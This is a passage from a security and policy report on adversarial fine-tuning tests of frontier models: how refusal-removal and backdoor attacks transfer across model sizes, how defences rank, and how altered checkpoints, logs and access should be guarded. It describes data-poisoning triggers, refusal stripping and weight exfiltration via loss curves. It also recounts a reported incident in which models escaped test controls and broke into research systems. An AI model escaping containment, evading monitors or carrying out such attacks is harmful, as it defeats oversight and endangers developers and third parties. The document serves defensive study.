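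*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of model sizes, with attacks on Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples was one of the methods that worked. The finding that ordinary refusal training doesn't survive tampering therefore carries over from very small models to very large ones. This is the best-supported case of transfer in this field.

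Particular attacks carry over between models less reliably, and a dangerous attack can look harmless if it is tested only on a smaller model. Bowen and colleagues note that the coded attack on GPT-4 failed on GPT-3.5, which couldn't learn the code.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey, reports a similar failure. One published attack plants a hidden behaviour through training data in one or two languages, and the behaviour then appears in others. The original paper reported success rates generally above 90% on GPT-4o and on BLOOM-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. In the survey's simplified rerun on three models with 1 to 4 billion weights, the behaviour never spread to another language.

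Attacks can also work less well on newer models. BadEdit, which uses model editing to make a trigger word change the model's answer, worked almost perfectly on GPT-2. In the survey's six combinations of newer model and task, its success rate never exceeded 40% and was at or near zero in three.

### Whether defences keep their ranking

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* includes one of the few comparisons of the same defences at several model sizes. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama models answered after their refusal directions were removed, with all versions of the edit counted together.

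| Model size | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 68% | 38% | 16% |
| 3 billion weights | 59% | 41% | 22% |
| 8 billion weights | 85% | 73% | 26% |

TAR was the better defence at every model size, so a team that used the smallest model to choose between the two would have chosen correctly. But the team would have greatly overestimated how much SEAM helps larger models, because SEAM cut the attack's success by 44% in the smallest model and by 14% in the largest. Part of the increase in the attack's success with model size may be due to the experiment trying three versions of the edit for each layer. Larger models have more layers, so the experiment tried 96 versions on the largest model and 48 on the smallest.

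The ranking was less consistent across models under prefilling. TAR did better than SEAM in the two smaller models, with 3% of requests answered in each, compared with 14% and 20% for SEAM. In the largest model, SEAM did slightly better, with 6% answered compared with 9% for TAR.

Changing the model family can matter more than changing the size. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models with 8 billion weights each. TAR lowered the average harm score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama 3 chat model, but had no effect on the Llama 3 base model or Qwen3. They also searched for better settings for Booster, a defence meant to weaken the effect of harmful training steps. Against a deliberately weak attack, the new settings cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3, but only to 0.41 on the Llama base model. These gains varied by model, but against the full-strength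 attack, every version of Booster and TAR in this experiment ended at 0.82 or higher on all three models.

The survey tested three defences against BadEdit, a model-editing attack, on classifying film reviews, and Vaccine ranked worst in one model and best in another. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, Vaccine raised the attack's success rate from 21% to 40%, while the other two defences cut it below 5%. In a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, Vaccine cut the rate from 11% to under 4%, the lowest of the three. None of these defences was designed to stop model editing, so the reversal may be due more to an unsuitable test than to Vaccine itself.

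There is no evidence on how purpose-built defences perform at frontier scale. Hossain and colleagues tested larger models, but only without added defences. O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering on models of up to 6.9 billion weights, and the relearning attack on selective gradient masking used models of up to 254 million. Kimi K2, at about a trillion weights, is some 125 times as large as the models in most of these experiments. Masking leaked less as the small test models grew, but extrapolating that trend to models ten thousand times larger would be rash.

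If a simple attack breaks a defence on a small model, a developer has good reason to doubt the design and should demand strong evidence before relying on it in a larger model. If the defence survives, the result justifies little more than a test on a larger model.

### Why capability results transfer worst

A weak model remains weak after its refusals are removed. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from about 55% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to about 85% in the 405-billion-parameter one, and removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying this accuracy by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. If both models complied with 95% of requests, the estimates would be 0.52 and 0.81. These figures understate the contrast because guessing alone gets 25%.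 The large model scores about 60 points above that level, and the small one about 30.

For most of the original models, the estimate stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, so tests of the released versions would have missed the growth. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, and multiple-choice questions are a rough proxy for dangerous help. A small stand-in can also exaggerate how much an attack would damage a larger model. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models.

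Scores on such questions rise gradually, but success rates on long tasks can change much more abruptly. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps, and a model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), while one that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes it 60% of the time. If adversarial fine-tuning adds two percentage points per step, the weaker model's success rate rises from 11% to 14%, and the stronger model's from 60% to 74%. A team that measured only the weaker model would conclude that the training achieved very little.

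This problem was extreme in OpenAI's simulated networks, where every model scored zero, so the scores can't be used to estimate how close a stronger model might be to succeeding.

The main argument against judging a frontier model by a weaker stand-in is that the weaker model can't reveal an ability it doesn't have. Developers worry about their strongest model because it may be the first that can do something dangerous. Testing a weaker model is still useful if researchers manage to train it past a danger threshold, because the developer should then assume that an attacker could do the same with the stronger one.

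### How far public models trail

One reply is that public models aren't far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI similarly estimated an average lag of four months for early 2026, and compared the gap in scores to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

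A safety team can therefore run any attack on a public model that scores as well as the best closed models did in early September. Today's public models are more than capable enough to stand in for last year's closed models. A developer could use them to check its earlier judgements, for instance by testing whether an attacker could in fact gain an ability it had called out of reach.

The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity, one of the most important areas here. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). GLM-5.3's jump on ExploitBench suggests that a few months can make a large difference. Raschka also notes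 that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. An insider could steal one of those models, so the relevant gap for theft may be longer than the published one.

Two models with equal scores aren't necessarily equally easy to tamper with. Their refusal training and gaps in knowledge may differ, and the differences between Llama and Qwen suggest that this affects how easy they are to tamper with.

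Testing a public model also can't show how dangerous a closed model's stolen weights would be during the months when the closed model is more capable and theft would give an attacker something new. Once a public model catches up, it becomes an adequate stand-in, but by then an attacker has much less reason to steal the closed one.

### Which tests can move

| Question | Where to test it | What the evidence supports |
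|---|---|---|
| Do the attack program, the test questions and the judge work? | Any capable public model | Most faults don't depend on the model |
| Does ordinary refusal training survive fine-tuning? | Public models | The same answer from 1 to 405 billion weights |
| Does a new attack break a type of defence? | Public models of several sizes and families | A success counts for much more than a failure |
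| Which defences deserve more work? | Public models of several sizes and families | Rankings sometimes change with the model |
| How much work does it take to break this model's safeguards? | The frontier model | Effort varies with size, family and settings |
| Has this model lost a particular piece of knowledge? | The frontier model | The answer depends on its own training |
| How dangerous could an attacker make it? | The frontier model | A weaker model gives only a lower bound |

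If safety teams studied the first four questions on public models, they would do most of the experimental work outside the protected environment, and only finished attack programs would have to enter it.

After testing an attack on a smaller model, researchers would still have to search for good settings on the larger one. The survey found that adapters couldn't plant a hidden behaviour in agents built on models with 1 to 4 billion weights, although the attack's inventors had used adapters successfully on models with 6 to 13 billion. A team that runs 40 trials of each attack on a public model might take the best five settings and search around them on the larger model. If it carried over only the best one and the attack failed, it wouldn't know whether the safeguard had held or the settings were wrong for the larger model.

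## Who may run the tests, and what happens to the altered model

When a tampering test on a frontier model succeeds, the developer has a version of its best model that will help with almost anything. Testers who train the weights directly produce a complete altered checkpoint, while those who train an adapter produce a much smaller file that has the same effect once it is combined with the original weights. A thief would have to steal the checkpoint and the adapter in different ways, so the developer has to guard them differently.

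### What a successful test leaves behind

An altered checkpoint is as large as the original model, so limits on outgoing data slow the theft of either equally. How much worse it would be to lose the altered one depends on the test. If the testers only removed the refusals, a thief who took the original could repeat their work cheaply, so the altered checkpoint would save them little. If the testers also trained the model in biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the thief would benefit from specialist data and expert help that might be hard to find elsewhere.

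An altered checkpoint is one more copy to guard. RAND points out that securing one copy of the weights well doesn't help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Suppose a company keeps its original model and ten altered checkpoints in eleven separate places, each with an independent 1% chance of theft in a year. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%. If all eleven were on the same server, the chance would stay near 1%. RAND therefore wants companies at SL3 to keep weights in a few centrally managed locations, on machines that aren't also used for less sensitive work.

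Output limits protect an adapter much less than they protect the full weights, because a small adapter could get out within days. A closed model's adapter is safe mainly because it does nothing without the original weights. A developer can strengthen this protection by ensuring that no single person can take both, for instance by encrypting the adapters with a key that the people in charge of the weights don't hold.

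Anyone can download an open model such as gpt-oss, so an adapter that gave it new biology skills would be as dangerous as the complete altered model. RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model that is already public, but that reasoning applies only to the original weights.

The test also leaves behind the harmful dataset used in the attack. A thief could use it to fine-tune any capable open model without stealing any weights.

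| What the test leaves | Size, for a 1 TB model | What else a thief needs | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered checkpoint | 1 TB | Machines to run it | Output limits and few copies |
| Adapter for a closed model | About 2.3 GB | The original weights | Separate storage and keys |
| Adapter for an open model | About 2.3 GB | A free download | Strict access, or deletion |
| Harmful dataset | Kilobytes to about 1 GB | Any capable open model | Strict access, or deletion |

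### Storage, logs and deletion

Testers need to keep very few of the models they make. A test with 320 training runs would produce 320 TB of full checkpoints, most of which would be useless once the judge had scored their answers. The attack program can delete those as soon as they are scored.

The company still has to permit the program to create the altered checkpoints. RAND's SL3 approval rule for full copies was written for cases such as duplicating a production model, but an altered checkpoint is a copy for practical purposes. A senior executive couldn't sensibly approve 320 copies one by one. Each approval can cover a number of copies fixed in advance, so one decision could allow 320 temporary checkpoints that never leave the server.

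A few of the altered models may be worth keeping, since a second team may want to repeat the measurements and the security team may want to test its monitoring on a model that misbehaves. Developers can instead save the data, settings and random seed and rerun the attack when somebody needs the model. This works well for an attack that takes an hour but badly for a long reinforcement learning run. The saved recipe is also much easier to steal than a checkpoint, although the recipe for a quick, well-known attack would reveal little. It seems reasonable to delete models produced by quick attacks and keep only a few that took a lot of work to make.

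Backups make it hard to delete every copy of an altered model. A developer can get around this by encrypting each altered model with its own key and destroying the key when the test ends, which makes every copy unreadable. But experts told RAND that even in well-defended companies, certain people in operations or legal departments may have emergency access to all the encryption keys. RAND's SL5 measures rule out any such access. A training service for a closed model could also make saved adapters expire after a short time by default, whereas Tinker makes expiry optional.

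Logs need the same care as the models. RAND wants companies to log all sensitive interactions from SL2 upwards, and at SL4 to protect the logs in hardware so that an intruder can't rewrite them. A full log of a tampering test would include thousands of answers, some dangerous to read, from a model that no longer refuses requests. Thiergart and colleagues count a protected model's outputs among the assets to defend, because a rival could use them to train a similar model. A company could limit its ordinary log to who ran which program, when, and how much data came out. It could keep the answers with the altered model and delete both together.

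### How many people get access

At SL3, RAND allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights in an environment with limited output, at most 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 to make copies. People have to renew their permissions periodically. Sensitive actions also have to wait for a review by security staff, which RAND admits may cause a significant delay.

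These caps cover the whole company. A safety team that wants ten places on the isolated network must compete for them with everyone else who needs direct access, such as interpretability researchers. RAND does not cap the number of people who may use the hardened functions of a training service. If testers ran their routine fine-tuning attacks through such a service, the team could save its places for people who invent new attacks.

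RAND's experts were divided over the deeper cut, which would limit access to the low tens of people. As a rough calculation, if each person with access had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a thief in any year, cutting access from 100 people to 30 would lower the yearly chance of at least one thief from about 10% to about 3%. That reduction is worthwhile, but it isn't enough on its own to protect a model that a foreign intelligence service badly wants.

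The calculation also treats everyone's access as equally dangerous. Someone who can send out only a few megabytes a day is much less of a threat than someone who can copy the whole model. RAND similarly writes that better interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. A company with good interfaces could probably tolerate a larger team of testers than one where every tester handles checkpoints.

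RAND's SL3 rules also bar the weights from any third-party service. An outside evaluator therefore has to run the model on the developer's machines rather than on ones it rents. This makes it harder for the evaluator to keep its methods private, as the UK AI Security Institute did with the attack it contributed to Che and colleagues' study.

### Vetting and dual authorisation

The SL5 draft relies more on grading each job than on headcount. Thiergart and colleagues assign every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the candidate and their references.

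The obligations grow with the level. People at SenL-3 have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves the company. The SenL-5 restrictions make sense for adversarial fine-tuning because a tester who resigns still remembers which attack worked.

The draft requires companies to repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. This is less often than at RAND's SL3, a lower security level, where people with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. The draft also calls for intensive monitoring of SenL-5 staff between screenings, which may make up for the longer gap.

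Colleagues can also give useful warnings. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking secrets out of their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting has limits, because a company can't search government records as an intelligence agency can. Their draft leaves open whether SL5 is possible without government help.

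Partly for this reason, the draft also requires two people to approve certain actions before the system will carry them out (dual authorisation). For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. A company can enforce dual authorisation by splitting a cryptographic key between the two people so that neither half works alone. In rooms where staff can reach the protected network, two authorised people must be present at all times, and only people at SenL-5 may enter without an escort.

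Requiring two people to copy the weights could greatly reduce the risk of theft. If 20 people can each copy the weights alone, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is dishonest is about 2%. If copying takes two people, both must be dishonest. There are 190 possible pairs, each with a one in a million chance of this, so the total chance is about 0.02%. This calculation assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others', but a spy who has recruited one employee may try to recruit a second. Companies can make that harder by changing who is paired with whom.

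A second signature also does little good if the person signing doesn't understand the request. A custodian can easily see what is wrong with a command to copy the model to an unknown machine, but will find it much harder to spot a few lines in a long attack program that hide weights in the digits of a loss curve. Tampering tests should therefore sometimes require approval from another researcher who can read the code, as well as from the custodian.

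The draft reserves its strictest protection for "covered models", which have passed a capability threshold that the company sets. Adversarial fine-tuning could raise a model above that threshold during a test, so a company would do better to choose the level of protection before training starts, based on what the altered model might be able to do.

### What developers' own policies cover

Developers keep models without safeguards even when they aren't running adversarial fine-tuning tests. Wallace and colleagues used their helpful-only version of o3 to estimate the most that an attacker using the product could get from o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. The helpful-only model also gives a fair estimate of what a thief could get by removing the refusals from a stolen copy, but not of what the thief could get by also training it in biology.

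OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development for any model at the highest risk level, Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI first put a model, Astra, at this level in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A version of Astra altered for a test would presumably fall under the same rule, whereas a policy that applied only at release would not cover it, because no customer would ever use it.

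When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced recommended security levels, it explained that someone with access to a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the current version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April (Google DeepMind, 2026), adds a stricter standard called Security Level 2+, but the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. If the numbering follows RAND's, this standard falls short of SL3, where researchers lose direct access to the weights. Google DeepMind's staff could then run tampering tests in the usual way, but the altered models would be easier to steal than at SL3.

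Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, provides for outside review of the company's risk reports and sets terms for choosing reviewers and giving them access. A reviewer checking a tampering test could learn a lot from the scores, the attack program and a sample of answers. But to find out whether a better attack would have done more damage, the reviewer would need to be able to train the model.

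### Whether the two European demands conflict

Under the European code of practice, developers should both give evaluators adequate access to a model and harden every interface to unreleased weights. These demands appear incompatible.

Giving evaluators access is usually compatible with keeping the weights secure, because evaluators need to work with the weights but rarely need their own copy. Through a training service with a hardened interface, an evaluator can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and measure the result. Evaluators who need to run new software can do so on a server with limited output. Neither arrangement gives anyone the non-hardened access that companies should minimise under the code.

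A company that hasn't built such an interface still has to choose between giving an evaluator a checkpoint and offering a weaker test. It can defend the weaker test on security grounds, since under the code developers choose their own security measures. A regulator could reasonably ask a company that refuses deeper access what it has done to make that access safe.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate policy for the company's legal duties and covers models under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI uses it alongside the Preparedness Framework, which may go further than the law requires. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside partners who run its higher-risk tests. These controls could help with the practical problem, provided they don't rule out the attacks evaluators most need to try.

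### When the model itself breaks out

Caps and vetting are meant to stop dishonest people. A capable model that can run programs may also escape a test environment by itself, which is a worry when the model has no safeguards.

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They then broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the damage. OpenAI reports that nobody intended this and that the models were trying to solve the test problems. It had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' true abilities, and it says its product guardrails would have classified the activity as unsafe.

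Training safeguards out of a model's weights may differ from disabling them for a test, but a safety team that does it faces the same danger. To learn what the model can do, the team has to remove its refusals, but it can leave the protections around the model in place. A monitor that intervenes only when the model tries to leave the environment won't lower the model's score on the assigned task.

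OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing used to run them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring every internal use that involved tools.

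Adversarial fine-tuning may weaken detectors of this kind, because it changes the activity they inspect. For example, after fine-tuning had weakened a model's refusals, Cao and colleagues' probe missed many harmful requests when applied just before the answer began. OpenAI's detectors are surely better than a simple probe and look for different things, but a safety team should still check that they work on the altered model before giving it any tools.

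Many tampering tests don't need tools. For example, a model can answer biology questions on a server with no network connection. OpenAI's worst-case biology training was an exception, because part of the model's improvement came from using a web browser. A team could give the model a stored collection of web pages instead, but the test might then understate what an attacker could achieve with the live internet.

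Poor containment also slows safety research. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored the work gradually, prioritizing safety and alignment, but many experiments were still on hold in mid-August. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues counts misaligned models as a kind of insider threat but leaves specific measures against them to later versions.

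### What to publish

OpenAI published the results of its worst-case training of gpt-oss but did not release the altered weights. Wallace and colleagues considered whether their paper might help attackers. They decided that the benefits of openness outweighed that risk, because they described their methods only in general terms.

Withholding a version of gpt-oss that had only been trained not to refuse requests would have protected very little. Wallace and colleagues note that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, and removing refusals takes little skill. There was more reason to withhold the version trained on biology, because an attacker would have needed expertise to assemble some of the data.

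When a developer keeps the altered model private, nobody outside can repeat the experiment or find out whether a stronger attack would have gone further. METR, for example, reviewed the method from a draft and transcripts. Qi and colleagues were able to show how fragile RepNoise and TAR were because they could download the defended models and rerun the original attacks. If those models had stayed private, other developers might have gone on trusting the defenses.

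Publishing every detail of an attack on a closed model can do harm immediately. Only someone with the weights could use the attack on that model, but most attacks also work on open models. A developer could instead publish the attacker's assumed budget, the number of trials, the scores throughout the attack and whether the safeguard broke. Readers could judge the strength of the test from these without the dataset or the settings. Outside evaluators could use the data and settings to rerun the attack on the developer's server, with the same limits on what they take away.
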